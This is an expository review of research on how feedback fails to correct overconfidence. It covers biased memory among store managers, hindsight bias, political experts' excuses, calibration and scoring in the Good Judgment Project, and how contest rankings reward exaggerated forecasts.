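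One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are unrelated, and the instructor's comments have no effect. An unusually good performance tends to precede a worse one, and a bad one tends to precede a better one, because extremes are rare. The instructor's model doesn't account for this regression to the mean. If they praise every above-average performance and criticise every below-average one, they see results fall by 0.8 standard deviations on average after praise and rise by the same amount after criticism.

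The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise even fairly good performances, despite disliking the dishonesty. If the penalty for this dishonesty is twice the distance between the performance and the average, the instructor ends up criticising everyone outside the top 19%. The feedback has entrenched the mistake and slightly amplified it. The apparent advantage of criticism over praise has grown from 1.60 standard deviations to about 1.76, because only outstanding performances now receive praise, and these drop further on average the next time.

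### Blaming the team

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) applies the idea to overconfidence. It considers someone who overrates their own ability, never questions that opinion, and tries to learn about something else that affects the results, such as their colleagues' ability.

In a simplified version, a manager and a team each contribute 50 points, for a total of 100. The right amount to delegate equals the team's ability, and each point of error in delegation reduces output by half a point. The manager believes their own contribution is 60.

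At first the manager rates the team correctly at 50 and expects 110 points, but gets 100. Since the manager does not doubt their own ability, they conclude that the team is weaker than they thought and delegate less. That reduces output, which makes the team look weaker still. The process stops when the manager rates the team at 30. Output has by then fallen to 90, which is what the manager now expects from their own contribution of 60 and a team worth 30, so they have no reason to revise the rating.

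If company policy had fixed delegation at 50, the manager would have rated the team at 43 and output would have stayed at 100. Being free to act on what they learned made both the manager's belief and the results worse. With higher stakes, where each point of error in delegation lowers output by three quarters of a point, both end up even lower, with the manager rating the team at 10 and output falling to 70. This is the opposite of the common expectation that people learn better when mistakes do more damage.

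Underconfidence does much less damage than overconfidence. A manager who rates their own contribution at 40 is pleasantly surprised at first and overrates the team. They then delegate too much, output falls, and the disappointment lowers their opinion of the team. Their rating of the team settles at 57 and output settles at 97. Overconfidence can be harmless if the best action depends only on the combined ability of the manager and the team, because the manager's two errors then cancel out.

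All of this depends on the assumption that people never revise their opinion of themselves. Heidhues and colleagues defend it with psychological evidence that people strongly resist lowering that opinion. Three experiments have tested how far the assumption holds.

### Overconfidence that weakens

In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) had students take five tests marked by a computer that credited only some of their correct answers. Overconfident students believed the marker was harsher than other students did, as the theory predicts. But they already believed this after the first test, and Marray and colleagues found no significant evidence that later results made them more pessimistic. Five rounds may be too few to see the effect.

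Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, did find that feedback can make guesses worse. Their 171 participants had four attempts to guess a hidden number, with feedback that also depended on how they had ranked in an IQ test. When the feedback depended on their guesses, overconfident people moved further from the hidden number with each attempt. The effect was smaller than the theory predicted because some people revised their view of their own rank. The share with an accurate view rose from 7.6% to 25%, although almost 80% of the overconfident participants remained overconfident. In a later version, 155 people received feedback that depended on a stranger's rank. Overconfident participants were more willing to lower their estimate of that rank, and their guesses strayed less from the hidden number.

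In the longest test, reported in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) gave 128 people feedback from 1,000 periods of investing in a project of unknown quality. Profits also depended on their rank in an IQ test. Beforehand, 42 of them were certain that they ranked in a higher group than they did. By the end, these 42 were investing about 11 points below the best level on a 100-point scale. Perfect Bayesian learners with the same starting beliefs would have been about 17 points below it. The theory also predicts that people do worse when their own investments determine the feedback, but Özyılmaz found no such difference.

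By the end, 22% of the overconfident group (about nine people) gave some probability to their true rank, which they had originally ruled out. A Bayesian could not make this change, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Average overconfidence in the group also fell significantly. But feedback can evidently lead people into wrong models too, since 13% of those who had originally allowed for their true rank (about eleven people) now ruled it out and rated themselves above it.

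### Where wrong models come from

These experiments start with a mistaken belief and follow its effects. Two 2025 papers examine how people first form models from data and how readily they replace those models.

In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) showed 784 people the results of 40 past projects, each with a colour and a playing-card suit. Projects of one suit succeeded 80% of the time and those of the other 20%. Among projects of the same suit, colour made no difference. But colour and suit tended to go together, so to anyone who saw only the colours, projects of one colour succeeded 65% of the time and those of the other 35%. Half the participants saw the colours first and half saw the suits first. Then everyone saw the complete table of colours, suits and results.

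After seeing the full data, 79% of people who had started with colour said that it mattered, compared with 69% of those who had started with suit. They estimated its effect at about 7 percentage points, compared with 5 in the other group, when the true effect was zero. These differences are small, and the high percentages in both groups suggest that many people would have misread the table whatever they saw first. Grass and colleagues found a significant lasting influence only among people who spent little time on the full table relative to the first one. This fits the idea that people keep old models because they do not look hard enough at new evidence. However, the participants chose how long to spend, so the experiment does not prove that more time would have helped.

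People also differ widely in what they learn from the same data. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2025), participants studied records of imaginary machines with two lights and a sound, took notes, and later used only those notes to predict the sound from the lights. They were right 71% of the time, while the best possible score was 81%. About a quarter came within three points of the best score across all the data sets, and another quarter fell at least 15 points short. Pairs of participants with identical data made opposite predictions 28% of the time. People tended to make the same kind of error from one machine to the next, either ignoring a relevant light or relying on an irrelevant one.

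Fréchette and colleagues compare the first of these errors to one made by experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, described in a 2014 study by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein. The farmers had handled pods of every size for years but ignored size when planting, because they did not think it affected the harvest. According to Grass and colleagues, trial data alone did not change this, but the farmers improved once they received a summary. The participants with the lights and sounds had a similar difficulty. Only about half of them summarised the important patterns in their notes, and those who just copied down the observations found it harder to use the patterns later, even though their notes contained all the information needed.

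## Store managers who misremember their past results

The participants in these experiments had their past results on a screen or in their notes. At work, people often rely on memory instead, and remembering their results as better than they were can undo the effect of even very clear feedback. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied whether this happened among about 230 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Each manager ran one store, typically with about 14 employees.

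Every quarter the company ranks its managers on profit, sales growth, a regional manager's assessment and a score from an undercover customer. Their bonuses depend on this rank, with a median of 36% of basic salary in the top fifth and 13% in the bottom fifth. Each manager receives a table with the full ranking and discusses it with a senior manager. Half of the managers in the study had been with the company for at least two and a half years, so they had seen many of these tables.

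In late 2015 Huffman and colleagues attended the managers' regular meetings and asked them which fifth of the next ranking they would most likely be in. A correct answer was worth $22. The researchers then asked each manager for their exact rank in an earlier contest, whose results had come out about two months before, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Managers could not confer or check their phones. The study had ten paid parts, but managers were paid for only one, chosen at random, so recalling their rank to within ten places earned them about 15 cents on average.

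### Predictions that past results do not support

When the next ranking came out, 47% of managers had predicted a higher fifth than they achieved, and 17% had predicted a lower one. This doesn't prove they were overconfident. Suppose one manager in six knows the top fifth is out of reach. The other five could each reasonably estimate a 24% chance of finishing there and a 19% chance for each of the other fifths. All five should then predict the top fifth, even though only a fifth of managers can finish there.

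Huffman and colleagues therefore worked out what each manager should have predicted from their own past results, and compared the actual predictions with several such benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Managers who predicted higher | Managers who predicted lower |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast from the last eight quarters | 48% | 21% |
| The manager's most common past result | 43% | 25% |
| Bayesian learner who remembers every result | 45% | 26% |
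| The same learner with private information | 43% | 25% |
| Bayesian learner with memory errors like the managers' | 24% | 23% |

The statistical forecast covers only the 77 managers with a long enough record. Their predictions were about half a quintile too high on average. Experience did not seem to help, since managers with less than two years in the job and those with more both got about 35% of their predictions right. A Bayesian learner would have corrected even a very overconfident starting belief within two years.

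Private information, such as knowing that an office block is about to open next door, could in principle justify some of the managers' optimism. But many managers can already infer roughly where they stand from their past ranks, so only strong news should change their bets. If managers are Bayesian learners, strong good news for some must be balanced by bad news for others. Even when Huffman and colleagues let the private information take whatever form best fitted the predictions, it explained very little of the overconfidence.

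### Remembering a better rank

The managers' memories, like their predictions, tended to be too favorable. Among those asked to recall their rank, 56% placed themselves more than ten places too high, and 24% more than ten places too low. The average error was over 30 places in a ranking of about 300. Managers who had finished near the top remembered their rank quite accurately, so the question was not too hard.

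Simple forgetting, or inattention like that found in the 200-round experiment, should make managers in the middle of the ranking err in both directions, but they mostly remembered doing better than they had. Memory was also least distorted for a part of the bonus that depended on a group of stores, which suggests that people mainly protect their opinion of themselves. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory study by Zimmermann in which people remembered feedback on an ability test accurately at first, but not a month later.

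Managers with flattering memories were also about 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to make overconfident predictions. When Huffman and colleagues added the managers' memory errors to their Bayesian model, predictions above and below the benchmark became almost equally common, as the last row of the table shows. The comparison somewhat favours this model because they assigned each manager to the type that best matched that manager's own prediction. But the model fit the data better than its rivals even without that advantage.

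### Correct learning from a flattering record

Suppose a manager finishes in the top half of the ranking 40% of the time, and remembers a quarter of the bad results as good ones. After 20 contests the manager has had 8 good results and 12 bad ones, but remembers 11 good and 9 bad. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and applies Bayes' rule to the remembered results will estimate the chance of a good result at about 55%.

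More contests do not help, because the share of good results in memory is always

0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55.

After 20 contests, the standard error of the manager's 55% estimate is 11 points, so the true rate of 40% still looks possible. After 100 contests, or 25 years, the standard error is 5 points, and the true rate is three standard errors away. The extra feedback has entrenched the error by making the manager more certain of the same wrong number. The manager also appears perfectly calibrated, because they forecast a 55% chance of success each time and remember succeeding 55% of the time.

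A manager who knew how their memory worked could work out the true figure as (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. Huffman and colleagues included this self-knowledge in their model. They estimated that 40% of managers took flattering memories at face value, 31% adjusted for them and 29% remembered accurately.

### What one company cannot show

The study does not establish that bad memory caused the overconfidence. Managers made their predictions just before they tried to recall their past ranks, so someone who had forgotten the old rank might have guessed one to match the new prediction. A desire to feel competent could also have distorted both the prediction and the memory. In a better test, researchers would remind a random half of the managers of their real ranks before they made predictions, then check whether that half predicted more modestly than the rest.

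The managers also named only their most likely fifth, without saying how sure they were, so the study shows that years of feedback failed to correct a bias, but not that managers became more certain over time, as the manager in the example does. The company encourages managers to take pride in their rank and holds parties for the best performers, so memories may be more accurate in a workplace where performance matters less to self-esteem.

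*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (2021) provides similar evidence from outside the company. Investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades and then looked up the real figures. They remembered higher returns than they had earned, and those with larger errors were more overconfident and traded more often. The bias came partly from distorting returns and partly from forgetting bad trades.

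### Losing the surprise

Forecasters can also misremember what they expected. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some did not know how the war ended, while Fischhoff told the others that one of the four outcomes was the true one.

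Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Across four stories and 24 comparisons, being told an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by 11 points on average, even when the outcome Fischhoff reported was false.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9 points more likely than students who had not read it did. The gap was about the same in a third experiment, where students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered.

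Unlike these students, the people Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested in *I Knew It Would Happen* had made forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

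FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 results and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect in the second experiment's task. The bias is probably real, but the 11-point average is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate past surprises test their beliefs very weakly and so find little reason to change them. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Their average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Now suppose they misremember each forecast as ten points closer to the outcome, recalling 40% for the events that happened and 20% for the rest. Their remembered score is 0.20. They now seem to have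 some skill at telling which events would happen, although they gave every event the same probability.

### Does hindsight make people more confident?

Many researchers have assumed that repeated hindsight bias increases confidence in later judgments. In 1993 Dawson and colleagues studied doctors who estimated the results of a heart test before performing it. More experienced doctors were more confident but no more accurate. The researchers suspected that the doctors had seen many results without first committing to a prediction, and had felt each time that they would have been right.

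Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, tested this idea at the University of Oregon. In the larger of two main studies, 842 people recruited online had five seconds to decide which of two expressions was larger, such as 25% of 30 or 10% of 70. During training, some answered without learning whether they were right, some answered and then saw the solution, and some saw the solution at once and said what they would have chosen. This last group claimed they would have got 86% right, while the others actually got 75%. Everyone then predicted their score on a 45-question test, and most returned a week later to predict their score on another:

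| Training | Predicted score after training | Predicted score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without seeing solutions | 56% | 56% |
| Answered, then saw solutions | 66% | 66% |
| Saw solutions from the start | 64% | 60% |

People who had trained in hindsight were more confident than people who practised without seeing solutions, but their confidence did not differ significantly from that of people who answered first and then saw the solution. The hindsight group's confidence had not risen during training. The gap arose because the people who never saw solutions lost confidence, and a week later it was no longer significant.

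The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that hindsight amplifies overconfidence. Hindsight may instead protect people from the doubts they would have had after struggling with the questions themselves. All three groups scored about 75% on the test, so they were underconfident, and protecting their confidence made their predictions more accurate. The same protection would make predictions less accurate in a task where people start out overconfident, but Silverstein did not test one.

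### Nearly right, too early or unlucky

Even a forecaster who remembers both the forecast and the outcome can explain away a failed forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then determined how much a failed forecast should lower their confidence in their own view. The experts generally lowered their confidence by much less than the rule required, and explained the failure away.

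Some forecasters said they had been nearly right. Those who had expected Soviet hardliners to keep power could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded. Others said they were right but early, and that Quebec, for example, would still leave Canada one day. Others said their forecast had been sound until an event nobody could have foreseen, such as a sudden financial crisis, upset it.

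Any of these explanations can be true. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of falling within five years, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the government survives, the expert's confidence in the theory should drop to 36% by Bayes' rule. But if it survived only because a coup narrowly failed, and the expert's theory gave that outcome an 8% chance while the rival theory gave it 10%, confidence should fall only to 76%. The drop is smaller because a government that survives is much more likely to have escaped narrowly if the expert's theory is right than if the rival theory is.

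This holds only if the near miss is real evidence. If the expert would have found a close call in any five years of the country's history, finding one is not evidence, and their confidence should fall to 36% after all. The expert must also judge successes by the same standard. An expert who gets 10 of 20 forecasts right and leaves out five of the misses as close calls appears to have been right 10 times out of 15, or 67%. If five of the successes were equally close, leaving those out too brings the rate back to 50%.

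"Right but early" is a fair excuse if the theory said little about timing, but then the expert should not have put a high probability on a particular deadline. An unforeseeable event may be a reason to keep the theory, but it doesn't justify the probability, because a 90% forecast already allows a 10% chance for everything that might go wrong. If unexpected events upset three in ten of these forecasts, the expert should stop saying 90%, even if the theory is otherwise perfect.

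### What a written record can fix

An obvious remedy is to write forecasts down in advance. The people who misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips could then have checked their original answers. A written record would also correct the remembered Brier score of 0.20 in the earlier example.

A record helps only if people look at it. The store managers received their exact ranks in writing every quarter and still misremembered them. Before predicting the next result, a manager would need to go back to the old tables and count their past ranks.

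Forecasters can also explain away a failure that is on record. Tetlock's experts had stated in advance both their forecasts and how much each outcome should count against them, yet they still found reasons to make an exception. Forecasters can make this harder by writing down a deadline, who will decide whether the event has happened, and what would count as a near miss. They can't list every possible excuse beforehand, but they can write down how often they expect to need one. Someone who expects freak events to spoil one forecast in twenty, and then blames them for six of the next twenty, probably underestimated how often such events happen.

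## The Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers made political forecasts in a tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The forecasts were recorded in writing, had fixed deadlines and were judged by outsiders, which made failures especially hard to explain away. Five university teams competed at first. Philip Tetlock, who had studied political experts and found that they made many excuses for their failed forecasts, helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. After two years, it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

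IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. It wanted questions that mattered to US policy and would have a clear answer, usually within a year, and it tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible answer and could change their forecasts while the question was open, which was 114 days on average. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the project calculated a Brier score for each day from the forecaster's latest probabilities, then averaged the daily scores. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters could see their average score and their place on a leaderboard. They competed for status rather than money, since they earned $150 or $250 a year for taking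 part, however accurate they were.

The project also ran experiments on its forecasters. It randomly assigned some to work alone and others to online teams of about 15, whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. It also gave some forecasters up to an hour of training, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. The training included a short test of how well their confidence matched their accuracy, much like the calibration training psychologists had tried in the laboratory.

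Everyone saw their scores, so there was no comparison group that forecast without feedback. The tournament therefore can't directly show the effect of feedback, but it can show whether people with more experience of getting feedback forecast better.

### A small gap that outlasted the feedback

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap depended on how they worked:

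| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly lowered people's confidence, while working in teams mostly improved their accuracy. Even untrained people working alone did much better than the experts Tetlock had studied earlier, who were about 12 points overconfident and had rarely received prompt, clear feedback.

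The feedback probably doesn't explain this, because an individual forecaster could hardly have detected such a small bias. Distinguishing a 4.3-point gap from chance takes about 500 questions, by the sample-size formula given earlier, and the average forecaster answered 65.

The result of a single question could also be misleading. One question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored worse on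 this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31), so anyone who judged the training by this question would have concluded that it did harm. These scores use the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as those given so far.

Complete certainty should be easier to correct, because one miss is enough to refute it. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of their forecasts. These forecasts were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence. At these rates, someone who answered 65 questions would be certain about five of them and would have a 58% chance of getting at least one of the five wrong. According to Mellers and colleagues, forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period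 a question was open and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. They attributed the errors to a failure to update.

The Brier score did little to discourage overconfidence. On its 0-to-2 scale, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who claims certainty about events that happen 84% of the time averages a score of 0.32, compared with 0.27 for one who says 84%.

Moore and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether calibration improved within a year. They report in their results that it did, but in discussing limitations they say that they found no evidence of improvement over a forecasting year or over all three, and that forecasters were well calibrated from the outset. Average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy 57.0% in the first month of the tournament, compared with 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year. The smaller gap may not reflect learning, because the questions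 had changed in the meantime and any question tends to get easier as its deadline approaches. Moore and colleagues are clearer about longer experience, reporting that forecasters with one, two and three years in the tournament did not differ significantly in calibration.

If forecasters were well calibrated from the start, they can't have learned calibration from the tournament's outcomes. They may have been careful because they knew someone would score them, or because the website made them consider every possible answer. They were also unusually well educated and keen. The effect of the training lasted all year, and Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback helped preserve it, though they admit that their data offer few clues.

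The tournaments give little sign that feedback made forecasters too sure of themselves. In the second year, forecasters rated their expertise on each question by placing themselves in one of five equal groups. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44, so they underrated themselves on average. The ratings don't show whether forecasters came to trust their own judgment more over time, so feedback may still have entrenched their biases.

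### An hour of training and a year of practice

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment through all four years. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones every year, by between 6% and 12%. Having taken part before made no significant difference. These are the average scores of newcomers and veterans, again on the scale from 0 to 2, where always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50:

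| | Newcomers, untrained | Veterans, untrained | Newcomers, trained | Veterans, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Year 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

In both years, newcomers with an hour of training did better than untrained veterans with at least a year in the tournament. The untrained veterans' poor result in the third year could easily be due to chance. In the fourth year, only 26 of the 233 forecasters were veterans, too few for a useful comparison.

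The project didn't randomly assign people to be veterans, so other differences between the groups could have obscured a benefit of experience. Each year it moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which removed the best veterans from the comparison. This can't have mattered much, because even if they had scored twice as well as everyone else, removing them would only have worsened the group's average from 0.39 to 0.394.

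A bigger problem is that in the third year the project took in forecasters from rival teams in the IARPA programme, so some of the "newcomers" already had experience. The second year is a fairer test. Untrained veterans scored the same as untrained newcomers that year, although two other differences should have helped the veterans. People who were doing badly had more reason to leave, and some of the untrained veterans had received a different kind of training, in imagining scenarios, the year before.

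Changes in the questions affect this comparison less than comparisons between years, because newcomers and veterans chose from the same questions. Chang and colleagues also compared each score with the average for that question, so picking easy questions gave no advantage.

Effort seems to have mattered more than experience. In every year, people who made more forecasts per question had better scores, even after Chang and colleagues controlled for training and cognitive ability. In the second year, superforecasters, the project's name for members of its elite teams, made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.5 for everyone else. But people chose how often to update, and those who updated most may have been better forecasters anyway. Updating also improves a daily score without teaching the forecaster anything, because each revision can use the latest news. Chang and colleagues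 suggest that training worked partly by encouraging people to update more, but the evidence for this was statistically significant in only two of the four years.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of the lessons they had used. Those who said they had looked at comparable past cases made more accurate forecasts, while those who said they had conducted a post-mortem, reviewing how an earlier forecast had turned out, made less accurate ones. People mostly conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly, so this result doesn't mean that reviewing results is harmful.

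### Bias, information and noise

A better Brier score doesn't show what has improved. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical model to find out, and illustrate its terms with a bet on two fair coins. The forecaster has to give the probability that both will land heads. Someone who knows only the rules should say 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale. Other forecasters might do better or worse:

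- One sees the first coin land, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This is information, and it improves the expected score to 0.125.
- One wrongly believes that each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and always says 36%. This is bias, and the expected score is 0.20.
- One sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first. This forecaster also says 50% or 0%, but at random. This is noise, and the expected score is 0.25.

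In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster has only an impression of Z*, called Z. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z*. Information is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. Noise is the variance in Z minus that covariance. Noise resembles inconsistency in the lens model, but researchers can estimate it without knowing which cues people used.

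Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The three components interact, so the benefit of changing one depends on which others have already changed. They therefore averaged the results over every possible order. This table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score:

| | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
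|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The project designed the training to remove biases, but the training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in teams also made forecasters less biased and better informed. Teamwork alone may not explain this benefit, because the project told team members to question each other's reasoning. The project chose elite team members for their good scores, which erratic forecasters were unlikely to achieve, so the last row doesn't show the effect of joining an elite team.

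In this model, "bias" means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change, because Satopää and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Overconfidence, meaning forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100%, counts as noise. For example, the forecaster who watches the wrong coin gives forecasts that average a correct 25%, but each one is too extreme, which would look like overconfidence on a calibration chart. So the finding that training reduced noise fits well with Moore and colleagues' finding that it reduced overconfidence. Noise is also whatever the model doesn't otherwise account for, so it could include other systematic errors.

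The bias towards predicting change was large, and training barely affected it, although the training had specifically told people to look up base rates. Changes happened on about 19% of the questions. Someone with no other information, but with the same bias as untrained people working alone, would have put the chance of change at 33%. That figure would be about the same with training, and 28% for trained people in teams. The elite teams had almost no such bias.

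### Why first place goes to the bold

Even under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts don't give people their best chance of coming first. Suppose ten people enter a contest in which every question depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. Nine of them honestly say 50% on every question. The tenth picks a party and says 80% on every question that would resolve "yes" if that party won. If the party wins, the tenth forecaster scores 0.04 and everyone else scores 0.25. If it loses, the tenth scores 0.64 and comes last. This strategy has an expected score of 0.34, much worse than 0.25, but wins the contest half the time. An honest tenth forecaster would tie with the others and have a one-in-ten chance of winning a random tiebreak for first place.

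| Contest | Chance of winning by saying 50% | Chance of winning by saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions that depend on one election | 10% | 50% |
| 100 questions that depend on one election | 10% | 50% |
| 10 unrelated questions | 10% | 17% |
| 100 unrelated questions | 10% | 0.1% |

Adding unrelated questions removes the advantage of exaggerating, but adding questions that all depend on the same event makes no difference. Real contests fall somewhere in between. The supplement to Moore, Swift and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* lists at least 13 questions about Syria from the tournament's first two years alone. But the questions were varied overall, and Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between people's forecasts on different questions.

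Some forecasters do play to win. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the chance that each answer was correct. The winner also looked for positions that few competitors shared, because a forecaster can't pull ahead by being right when everyone else is too.

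Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much a forecaster could gain by distorting forecasts. Their forecaster knew the true probability of every possible answer and competed against 30 less skilled people on five unrelated numerical questions. Reporting honestly gave this forecaster a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, not far above the 9.7% that a random draw would give. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These figures probably overstate the gain a little, because Sempere and Lawsen used noisy simulations to pick the best of many distortions. The advantage of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once there were about ten questions.

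In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who changed their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random were the most likely to reach the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely, behind even unskilled forecasters, a few of whom got lucky.

A contest can encourage exaggerated forecasts even if no one plans to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who happen to exaggerate will tend to rise to the top, and others may treat the rankings as feedback on how to forecast. In the election example, the winner's score of 0.04 looks like evidence of great insight, and anyone who studied the winner's methods would learn to be overconfident.

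It is less clear whether this happened in the Good Judgment Project. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams in about the last ten days before a question closed, when their average forecasts fell below the true rate of change. They suspect that some superforecasters said 0% to gain a tiny advantage over rivals while a surprise was still possible. But the superforecasters may have honestly thought that nothing would happen. Five days before closing, their average forecast was below 5% for some events, and about 1% of those events happened, which is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

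### Scores and prizes that reward honesty

The daily scoring had a separate flaw that would encourage dishonest forecasts even without a leaderboard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a president will resign within two weeks, and otherwise the president will certainly stay until the question closes a year later. If the president resigns, the question closes early and those two weeks determine the whole score. If not, they count for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected Brier score of

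0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest when p is 74%, although the true chance is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The company that runs the site told them that it had raised the problem during the IARPA programme, but that other participants had voted not to fix it.

The flaw rewards people for predicting change, so it might explain some of the bias that Satopää and colleagues found. But the superforecasters, who cared a great deal about their scores, showed almost none of that bias a month before questions closed. The solution is to weight a question that closes early by the fraction of its scheduled time that it was open. In the example, the first two weeks would then have a weight of 2/52 under both outcomes, and the best forecast would be 10%. However, questions would count for less when they close early, which confuses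 new users on a site that already scores this way.

Correcting the score doesn't remove the incentive that comes from ranking. Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Suppose each person in the election contest gets tickets in proportion to 1 minus their Brier score. Someone who says 50% along with everyone else has a 10% chance of winning, and someone who says 80% has an 8.8% chance, so exaggerating no longer improves the chance of winning. But the lottery barely rewards skill, since even a forecaster who knew the election result and got a perfect score would win only 13% of the time. Making the number of tickets depend more steeply on the score would reward skill better but also bring back some of the advantage of taking risks.

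Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, so that one lucky guess about an election can't decide the ranking. This could take a long time. If each period depended on a single election like the one in the example, it would take about 20 periods before saying 80% stopped improving a forecaster's chance of finishing first.

Another option is to pay a group according to its score on a fixed set of questions. Members then gain nothing by beating each other and have a reason to share what they know. The Good Judgment Project took a step in this direction in its third year, when it stopped ranking people within their teams, which it worried made teammates compete, and ranked the teams against each other instead. A team can still exaggerate its forecasts to come first, however.

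None of these changes would be enough if people mainly want to be known for winning. Sempere and Lawsen therefore also suggest keeping winners anonymous, but organisers might then have to offer larger cash prizes to attract good forecasters.

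## Repeated underestimates of AI progress

A forecaster can learn very little from many outcomes if those outcomes all depend on one event. Forecasters of AI progress may face this problem. Since 2021 they have seen many results, most of them better than they predicted, but many of those misses could have the same cause.

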